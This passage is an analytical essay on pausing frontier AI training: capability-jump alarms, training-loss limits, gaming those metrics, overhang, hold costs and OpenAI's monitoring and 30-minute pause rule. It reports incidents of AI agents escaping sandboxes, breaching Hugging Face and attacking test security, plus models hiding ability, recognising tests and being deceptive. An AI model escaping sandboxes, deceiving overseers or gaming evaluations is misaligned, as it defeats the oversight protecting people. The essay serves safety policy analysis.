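It is also hard to make the retest independent of the first test. Suppose half of the false alarms come from a fault that is still there in the retest, such as a leaked set of questions. About half of the 495 safe checkpoints will then set off the alarm again, and a second alarm will raise the chance of danger only to about 21%. A useful retest therefore needs new tasks, and preferably a different scaffold and a different team. That takes time, and METR says one of its time-horizon evaluations takes at least one to two weeks.

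Retesting also dismisses some real alarms. The two-alarm rule would miss 36 of the 100 dangerous checkpoints, and that number wouldn't fall much if the misses were caused by a model hiding its ability. A clean retest should reassure the developer less if it used the same weak elicitation as the first test.

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the test. If the previous checkpoint was already close to a dangerous level, 10% might be a fairer guess than 1%, and a single alarm would then mean a 64% chance of danger. For a small model far behind the frontier, 0.1% might be more realistic, and the same alarm would mean less than 2%. So a developer has to consider how capable the model already was when interpreting a surprising score.

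The 14% figure is probably too high for a surprise trigger, because some dangerous checkpoints will perform as forecast and not set it off. If half of the dangerous checkpoints did, the trigger would catch about 40 of the 100 and still raise 495 false alarms, so the chance of danger after an alarm would be about 7%.

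## Would a limit on training loss be a better trigger?

Many of a jump trigger's false alarms would come from the tests, because scores change with the scaffold, the settings and the sample of tasks. Loss avoids much of this problem because a developer can measure it on a raw pretraining checkpoint without a scaffold. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. This would be a level trigger that uses loss as a proxy for a list of dangerous skills.

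### From probabilities to 0.76

OpenAI reports loss under its other name, log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.77

perplexity = e^0.77 ≈ 2.15

So the model was about as unsure as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Turning the sum around (e^−0.77) gives the typical probability of the right token, about 46%. The same conversion makes OpenAI's figures easier to read:

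| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above about 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A run of results on open mathematics problems |
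| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | More transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

Only about ten points of probability separate the model behind the original ChatGPT from one that solves problems mathematicians had left open.

### Knowing that, but not which

In a post that OpenAI published, Pachocki argues that a model's general ability comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text, and that prompting, fine-tuning and RL mostly draw out abilities the model already has. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve (the ones used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were nearly useless by GPT-4), but loss has stayed informative.

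He stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI filled in the right-hand column of the table afterwards. He says he doesn't know what new abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A developer can therefore use loss to predict that new abilities will probably appear, but not whether they will be for breaking into servers or proving theorems.

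That is an awkward basis for a rule about danger, but it suits a rule about whether developers are ready to continue. Pachocki expects that as loss falls, the current ways of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will recognise tests more often. He wants developers to commit to a limit they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This condition doesn't require anyone to predict which ability a model will gain next.

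The evidence that loss drives these abilities is weaker than it looks in the table. As thezvi points out, the leap in mathematics came with a lower loss, but everything else about the models was improving too. OpenAI's loss also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more useful. Du and colleagues' exam results support the idea that some scores start to rise at a particular loss, but only in their own small models and, again, only in hindsight.

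Pachocki concedes that losses are hard to compare between companies, that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, that it misses gains made outside pretraining, and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. That unknown minimum affects where to set a limit. If the minimum on OpenAI's code were 0.30, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would close 13% of the remaining gap. If it were 0.60, the same step would close 38%. Pachocki thinks that near the minimum, small reductions in loss will mean larger leaps in intelligence.

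### How steep is the curve?

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's published models. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November with a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the newer pace, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old one. Cotra and Denain's second line covers less than a year of models, so this is a rough guess, but a limit at 0.70 would probably bind in early 2027.

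Thezvi reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, partly because OpenAI's test set is small. Another worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer packs the same code into fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress. That might explain part of the flat stretch but not the steep fall in 2026.

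Anthropic's figures are some evidence that the fall is real. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year, which is 2.4 times as fast. An error in OpenAI's test set alone couldn't have produced this speed-up. It is much smaller than OpenAI's, though.

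### Comparing losses between companies

Taken at face value, 0.225 against 0.732 would put Anthropic implausibly far ahead. David Manheim objected to this sort of comparison in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token carries less information and is easier to predict. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

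Bits per byte corrects for this. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, roughly one character of English or code, and the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Take two models that predict the same 4,000-byte file equally well but use different tokenizers. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
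|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Total loss over the file | 800 | 800 |
| Log-perplexity (loss per token) | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop Model B but not Model A. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied to the criticism by saying that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard. Manheim objects that rivals shouldn't have to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair.

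Tokenizers can't account for the whole gap between the two companies, because Anthropic would need more than three times as many tokens for the same text, which seems implausible. The companies presumably also used different test sets. Bits per byte helps only if everyone tests on the same text. Microsoft has tested a model on OpenAI's test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. But Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case, and he suggested bits per byte and new test sets for wider use.

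The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI's test set is a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the curve because, given what they trained on, their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general ability. Models from a company that trains mostly on prose would also look weaker than they are. This problem seems solvable. A neutral body could keep a mixed set of unpublished texts and score everyone's models on it, and the AI Futures Project thinks a reasonable third party could build one fairly easily.

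### Gains that leave the loss unchanged

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection to a limit is that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. 机器之心 gives the figures he used, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Loss of its base model | Capability score |
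|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A training loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Pachocki had already conceded the general point, and he wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's numbers are still useful for estimating how much progress a loss limit would miss. GPT-4o and o3 are about 22 ECI points apart, which is about a year and a half of progress at the usual 15 points a year, with essentially no change in loss.

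Even when loss falls, capability doesn't rise at a steady rate with it. Between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the capability score rose by 4.7. Between Fable 5.2 and the unreleased November model, loss fell by 0.012, six times as much, and the score rose by 6.9. 机器之心 reports a similar finding by METR, that the rise in OpenAI's capability scores has sped up far less than the fall in its loss. Someone who wanted to cap capability at a certain level wouldn't know which loss to set as the limit.

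The gap could also widen once a limit is in force. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an article from the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is plausible that post-training alone could already turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter AIs despite the limit.

### Would a limit push companies towards riskier training?

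Kaplan expects that companies facing a cap on pretraining would train smaller, cheaper base models much harder with RL, and perhaps include ordinary next-token prediction in the RL stage. He thinks this is more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings where a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intense training can teach the model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty environments.

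Kaplan also offers some measurements, which are weaker evidence. Anthropic ran automated alignment audits on four models that went through post-training together. The misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell as the base model grew: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed. The comparison also doesn't quite fit his argument, because Anthropic varied the base model, whereas companies under a loss limit would keep the same base model and vary the amount of RL. Nobody has shown misalignment scores rising across copies of the same base model as the amount of RL increases.

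Kaplan acknowledges that lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors with less to read. This looks like the best argument for choosing loss over some other number, because here loss tracks a specific way oversight fails. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models will improve with pretraining too. That helps if the monitors can judge a model by its actions, but it helps much less if they rely on written reasoning and there is little of it.

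### Making the number look worse

Companies normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to keep it high, which is easy to do. In a deliberately silly example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a model never to output the letter Z. Any test text containing a Z then has a token with probability zero, so the loss is infinite, even though the model might be extremely capable.

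A less noticeable trick is to make the model put 10% of its probability on junk tokens at every step. The right token's probability would fall to 0.9 of what it was, which adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then measure 0.785. The ranking of the other tokens would not change, and the company could undo the change by ignoring the junk tokens.

An auditor who read the training code would spot either of these. Kaplan's examples are harder to police because companies might do the same things for honest reasons. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or use text diffusion, which doesn't learn by predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues add masked prediction and odd tokenizers to the list, and suspect it will sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming. They want technical auditors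 who read the algorithms and data and also briefly train the model to recover anything the company has hidden.

Kaplan argues that a company can cheat on loss with almost no harm to itself, since neither customers nor staff care about loss directly, while a company that wants a lower score on a capability index must either make its product worse or lie. This is persuasive for products on sale but less so for unreleased models, where a company could get a low score by testing with poor elicitation and no customer would notice. Manheim, by contrast, thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives, unless a company sets out to sabotage it.

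Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track other things alongside it:

- the model's general capability after all its training, using something like the ECI;
- its ability to evade monitoring, using internal tests built for the purpose;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in the work.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, would test the strongest unreleased models. Kaplan links the measures to Anthropic's proposed waiting period before a new model may help develop the next one. The list's main advantage over a limit on loss is that it covers the RL stage. Its weakness is that the capability scores arrive only after the company has built the model, and they have the same problems as benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and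 colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of measurement.

### Progress that piles up behind a limit

A limit on the loss of new models doesn't stop companies looking for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues use "overhang" for progress that a company has made but not yet used. Suppose OpenAI's methods keep improving at the 2026 pace, lowering loss by 0.013 a month, and a limit of 0.70 holds for six months. When it lifts, the company could train straight to about 0.62. Six months of gains would arrive in a single run, the kind of jump that supporters of a surprise trigger fear.

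The overhang also makes the limit fragile, because a company that broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the methods, could quickly catch up with the old trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too, a far more intrusive rule and presumably one much harder to check.

They still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because nearly every way of slowing down builds up an overhang. They note that Pachocki doesn't name a third party. Companies that had moved their chips to safety work, for example, could move them back. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Pachocki's version would also build up slightly less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because post-training could continue. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says he would rather cap compute,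 and that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe even when it is. If he is right, developers might never meet Pachocki's condition for moving on, or might meet it only by lowering the standard.

### Against a jump alarm

A limit on training loss can work before the new ability exists. A company could usually forecast from small models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, whether a run would cross a loss of 0.70, and plan a smaller run if so. A halt triggered by a capability jump can come only after a checkpoint has the ability and somebody has tested for it.

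Loss also reflects better methods, which were Hillebrandt's main concern and which a compute ceiling misses. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Hillebrandt's ceiling of 10²⁶ would have allowed all of these. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to decide which developers it covers, and Anthropic has been asking for a threshold ten times lower.

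A loss limit can miss a jump in a narrow skill, because such a jump hardly changes the average loss. Training on a batch of hacking transcripts could make a model much more dangerous without bringing it noticeably closer to the limit, while a hacking test might catch the change. Loss also doesn't predict what a model will choose to do. By Suleyman's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol's base model has a loss of about 0.82, so a limit of 0.80 would not have stopped it, yet Sol often tried to attack the security systems around a later OpenAI test.

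A limit on training loss might have worked better for a model like Mythos Preview. Its loss was 0.250, well below the 0.279 of the three Sonnets, and Anthropic could have seen that before RL began. AISI found the surprising cyber scores only when it tested the finished model. A limit between the two losses would have held Mythos Preview back, but only if Anthropic had happened to set it there in advance, and it would also have held back any harmless model that reached the same loss.

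A company could stop a run just above the loss limit, keep the checkpoint, and later push it below the limit with a small amount of extra training, because a checkpoint taken partway through a run hasn't had the final stage of its training schedule. To prevent this, the limit has to either apply to the loss the checkpoint would reach if the company finished the schedule or include a margin.

An unexpected loss could also be a better signal than an unexpected hacking score, because developers can forecast loss far more precisely. A checkpoint well below its predicted loss would mean that test text had leaked into the training data or that the method was better than the developer thought, and finding out which would justify a short hold. But Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and less of it to automation. If OpenAI had included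 those gains in its forecasts, this trigger might not have gone off at all during the steepest fall in loss in the company's record.

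## What follows from a confirmed jump, and what does a halt cost?

If a jump remains after a developer has retested the checkpoint on new tasks, rerun the older checkpoint in the same scaffold and found no leaked answers, the model is better than forecast. That doesn't show it is dangerous, so anyone who wants to stop the run needs to explain why beating a forecast matters apart from the level the model has reached.

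### The argument from a failed forecast

Developers decide in advance how strictly to isolate a model, who may use it, which dangers to test for and how closely to monitor it, based on how capable they expect it to be. If a checkpoint turns out much stronger than expected, these protections may still be good enough, but the developer has lost its reason for thinking so because it chose them for a weaker model.

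Safety cases make this argument more exact. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a safety case relies on a model scoring no more than 30 on a test of breaking out of sandboxes, and the next checkpoint scores 60, that premise is false and the safety case must be redone before anyone relies on it.

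OpenAI stopped work for a similar reason in September 2026, although the trigger was a failed security assumption rather than a missed score forecast. An agent got around its network restrictions during a training exercise meant to be offline. The company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to a statement reproduced by NDTV Profit. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

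The argument also covers skills that nobody tested, which may have risen along with the ones that somebody did. How much this matters depends on how broad the surprise is. Take the earlier illustration, in which forecast errors on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.1. If a model beats its forecast by 10 points on a single task, the best guess for an untested task is a miss of 0.1 × 10, or 1 point. If it beats the forecast for the average of 40 tasks by 10 points, the best guess for an untested task is

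10 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/40) ≈ 8 points

A surprise across many tests is therefore much better evidence about hidden skills than a spike on one test. This is awkward for a rule that relies on individual hacking or biology scores, because surprises in those scores are the weakest evidence about other skills.

### Why surprise is a poor measure of danger

Developers forecast task scores poorly, so surprises will be routine. Even with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals, a developer running ten independent test suites would see at least one score above its interval at about 65% of checkpoints. Many of those scores would be for harmless skills that no safeguard depends on, such as algebra or translation.

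A surprise trigger can also halt the less dangerous of two models. If a developer considers a score of 70 on a hacking test dangerous, the trigger would halt a model that scores 45 against a forecast of 20, but not one that scores 75 as forecast.

A supporter of the failed-forecast argument could answer that the developer of the stronger model has at least had time to prepare. That is a fair point if the developer did prepare, but then the preparation needs to be checked. A score of 45, however unexpected, is no reason to stop if the sandbox has already withstood determined attacks by a model that scores 60, but it is a good reason if the strongest model ever tested against the sandbox scored 30. A developer could write the score of the strongest model its sandbox has withstood into the safety case and act when a checkpoint passes it. This level trigger would rise as the safeguards improve,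 and it would keep most of what is right in the failed-forecast argument.

Nobody can list every assumption behind a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It also concedes that this documentation will be hard to make as rigorous as that in aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An unexplained score might be the first sign that an unwritten assumption is wrong. That seems a good reason to investigate the score, but a weaker reason to stop training in the meantime.

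### Stopping now or after a check

A developer can keep training while it runs more tests, then stop if the results are bad. So the only benefit of stopping immediately is the harm it prevents while the tests are running.

Take an invented run that costs $500 million and lasts 100 days. Holding it for 5 days while testers look for dangerous skills costs $25 million if the chips sit idle. Suppose there is a 14% chance that the model has reached a dangerous level, as in the earlier example of a single alarm. Suppose also that a model at that level would have a 2% chance of causing serious harm in those 5 days if training went on. Then

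chance that the hold prevents harm = 0.14 × 0.02 = 0.28%

harm at which the hold pays for itself = $25 million / 0.0028 ≈ $9 billion

If the harm would be smaller than about $9 billion, the developer should keep training while it tests. OpenAI defines severe harm as starting at hundreds of billions of dollars. For a $200 billion harm, the hold would avoid an expected loss of $560 million, about 22 times what it costs.

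The calculation is only as good as its inputs, and the 2% is a guess. The chance of danger also changes as results come in, which is the main argument for keeping a first hold short:

| What the developer knows | Chance that the level is dangerous | Harm at which 5 more days of holding pay |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm, then none on an independent retest | 3% | $42 billion |
| One alarm from a surprise trigger | 7% | $18 billion |
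| One alarm from a good danger test | 14% | $9 billion |
| Two independent alarms | 72% | $1.7 billion |

In the earlier example, the rule that treated any 14-point rise as a jump produced about four false alarms per run. At 5 days each, these would add about three weeks to the 100-day run and cost more than $100 million. Under the rule that required a second rise on fresh tasks, holds caused by false alarms would cost about $1 million per run.

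The $25 million may be too high, because a company can put the chips to other uses. OpenAI ran smaller experiments while its largest planned RL run was on hold. If other work recovered half the value, the break-even harm would fall to about $4.5 billion. But the $25 million leaves out delayed products, customers lost to rivals, and engineering work. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

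The speed of harm matters as much as its size. OpenAI later replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A team could have spent a whole day checking that alert and still stopped the agents in time, but a five-day assessment would have finished days too late. The replay somewhat overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI built it after the attack and knew what it had missed.

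### What changes when the model has tools

During pretraining a model doesn't run commands or open network connections, so it can do little in the next five days that a halt would prevent. The main immediate danger is that someone steals the weights, and a halt doesn't help much with that because the checkpoint is still on the company's disks. Better file security would help more.

In the RL stage, a model may run code and act for hours on networked systems. Even before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI considered frontier RL runs and internal deployments its riskiest work, because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. The same alarm should therefore lead to different decisions at different stages. The chances of harm below are invented, and the other figures are unchanged.

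| Stage | Chance of harm in 5 days if the level is dangerous | Harm at which an immediate hold pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, no tools | 0.01% | $1.8 trillion |
| RL with tools, strong isolation and monitoring | 0.2% | $89 billion |
| RL with tools, weak isolation | 2% | $9 billion |

During pretraining, a developer can nearly always test safely before deciding whether to halt. During RL it often can't, unless it has good reason to trust the isolation. It may also be able to stop only the tool use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided for each type of work whether it could resume. It gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to the new, more secure environments.

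Since November, OpenAI has held that the responsible way to train frontier models is without live internet access. Removing that access closes one of the quickest routes to harm, which makes it safer to test a model before halting its training.

### The 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for stopping based on a model's behavior rather than its scores. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to stronger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and tool use. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6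 Sol.

Ordinarily someone has to show that there is a problem before work stops, but here the team has to show that there isn't one. This burden of proof is workable for OpenAI because the pauses are short. On the invented run, an hour's pause costs about $210,000, so pausing is worth the money if one alert in a thousand prevents a harm of $210 million. The same burden of proof would be ruinously expensive after a capability jump, because nobody can prove in half an hour, or perhaps at all, that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

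OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's inference, the process of producing its outputs, adds about 20% to the compute that inference uses. If half of the hypothetical run's budget went to inference with tools, monitoring would cost $50 million, as much as two five-day holds. But monitoring works every day and can catch problems that no benchmark would reveal. It also makes an immediate halt less necessary, because a developer with good monitors takes less risk by continuing to train while it runs tests.

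The September incident is evidence against relying on people to stop a run. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to NDTV Profit, however, an automated shut-off failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines OpenAI published eight days after the incident include an alert that pages someone and automatically pauses the affected run. An automatic pause makes sense for this kind of alert because a model outside its sandbox can do damage in minutes, while a mistaken pause does little harm.

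### Who writes the forecast?

A company that has to pay $25 million every time a model beats its forecast has an obvious reason to forecast high. It can also widen the forecast interval until nothing falls outside it, or change its testing schedule to make an alarm less likely. If a sharp rise between two checkpoints triggers the alarm, the company can test more often, because a 30-point surge spread over ten tests shows up as ten rises of three points. If the alarm depends on comparing scores with a forecast, the company can test less often and have fewer chances to miss the forecast.

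A test schedule fixed before the run starts would deal with this. Companies' safety policies only partly provide one. METR notes that developers typically evaluate models before deployment, during training and after deployment, but a company with that policy can still choose which week of training to test in. The schedule would also have to specify the tasks and the scaffold, and allow extra tests only in addition to the planned ones.

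Lodging forecasts with an outside body before training would stop a company from quietly raising its forecast once the scores began to climb. The forecaster would still need some room to update, since teams change their recipes during a run. The simplest solution is to keep every version with its date and the reason for the change. The outside body could then score the forecasts, and there is a standard formula for this. For an 80% interval it is

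penalty = width of interval + 10 × (points by which the result falls outside it)

Suppose a developer honestly expects a score between 50 and 70, and the model gets 62. The penalty is 20. If the developer had padded the interval to 40 to 95, the penalty would be 55. Padding does better when the result is a real surprise. At a score of 80, the honest interval has a penalty of 120, while the padded one still has 55. Over many forecasts, though, honest intervals have the lowest average penalty. A regulator would have to attach consequences to the penalty, such as more frequent tests for bad forecasters, or companies would accept a poor forecasting record to avoid an expensive hold.

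Current rules may not give anyone a place to file such a forecast. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so a half-trained checkpoint seems to fall outside it. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) doubts that official paperwork would reveal what a company really thinks. He argues that Anthropic has already written one document to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. A company could do the same with forecasts, filing a cautious one and planning around a better one.

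Outside forecasters have less reason to pad their forecasts, but they know less. AISI's trends didn't include whatever Anthropic knew about the size of Mythos Preview. Outside forecasters would do better if they had the planned compute, the training data and the scores of smaller models in the same series, but companies guard this information. Embedded evaluators might get it, though Zvi reports that companies have so far given evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Even an evaluator with full access would need the company's own experiments to make a good forecast, so the company could still bias the forecast by choosing which experiments to run.

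### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could protect the weights better and work on the model's alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

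The company has used the time to work on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research on new models continues.

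Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Both waits are meant to keep each new model from being used immediately to develop the next.

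Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The blog Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. He gives median estimates and stresses that they are very uncertain.

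| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every model from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay slows progress by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company starts the later run with better methods. A loss limit would create the same kind of overhang. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it directly slows the use of each new AI model to build the next.

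Both Amodei and Lifland can be right, since a company can lose six weeks of sales without slowing research by six weeks. On the crude assumption that the same ratio applies to a five-day hold on a single run, the hold would delay dangerous capabilities by about seven hours. That is too little to justify a short hold as a way to slow AI down, so the hold is useful only if someone makes use of the five days.

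#### Could an outsider tell?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, because nobody has said who will check which jobs used the new model or whether the company will publish a log. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research.

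One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, wonders whether the pause caused any real delay, since Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replies that faking such a public promise would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

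Anthropic's public statements are not the only evidence for the delay. It had already told investors, in its filing of 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which convinces even Tech Trenches that Anthropic really did postpone something. But the filing doesn't show how long the run would otherwise have waited. An embedded evaluator with access to the cluster's job records could settle this in an afternoon, and a law that required a delay without giving evaluators that access would mostly punish honest companies.

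A developer that pauses alone takes a risk, which would be smaller if rivals could verify each other's pauses. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company cited the risk of one developer pausing while others did not. In November, OpenAI made a similar argument for common industry rules.

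### Four responses short of and including a halt

A developer with a confirmed jump has at least four possible responses, and each needs a different amount of evidence. Most of the debate about halting is only over whether to halt or continue training.

| Response | What stops | Evidence that should be enough | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | Nothing | One score above its forecast interval | A result on new tasks, or a known cause such as a changed scaffold |
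| Restrict internal use | Staff use outside the sandbox, and use of the model to improve later ones | A repeated rise past the strongest model that the safeguards have withstood | The safeguards withstand attacks by the new checkpoint |
| Hold | The run, or the part of it that uses tools, for a set number of days | A breach of a security boundary, or a confirmed rise in a model with tools when testers can't rule out a dangerous level | Results of the danger tests, or the deadline if nobody has new evidence |
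| Halt | The run and any further training from its checkpoints | A dangerous level that the developer can't contain | A new safety case that outside reviewers accept |

Retesting takes very few resources and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the skill is harmful, so a surprising score alone should always be enough to justify a retest.

Companies can restrict a model's use more easily than before because they now separate the stages of deployment. OpenAI requires one safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by its staff and another before public release, so a surprising model can stay at its present stage while training continues. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to the Straits Times. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company described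 the model as more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. No capability score would have shown these problems. OpenAI hopes to keep the same base model and give it more RL.

A hold needs an end date or a test for when to end it, and OpenAI's September pause had a test. The company said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system further. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, teams of OpenAI's own agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Finding these flaws in addition to the original gap is good evidence for using a hold to test the safeguards as well as the model.

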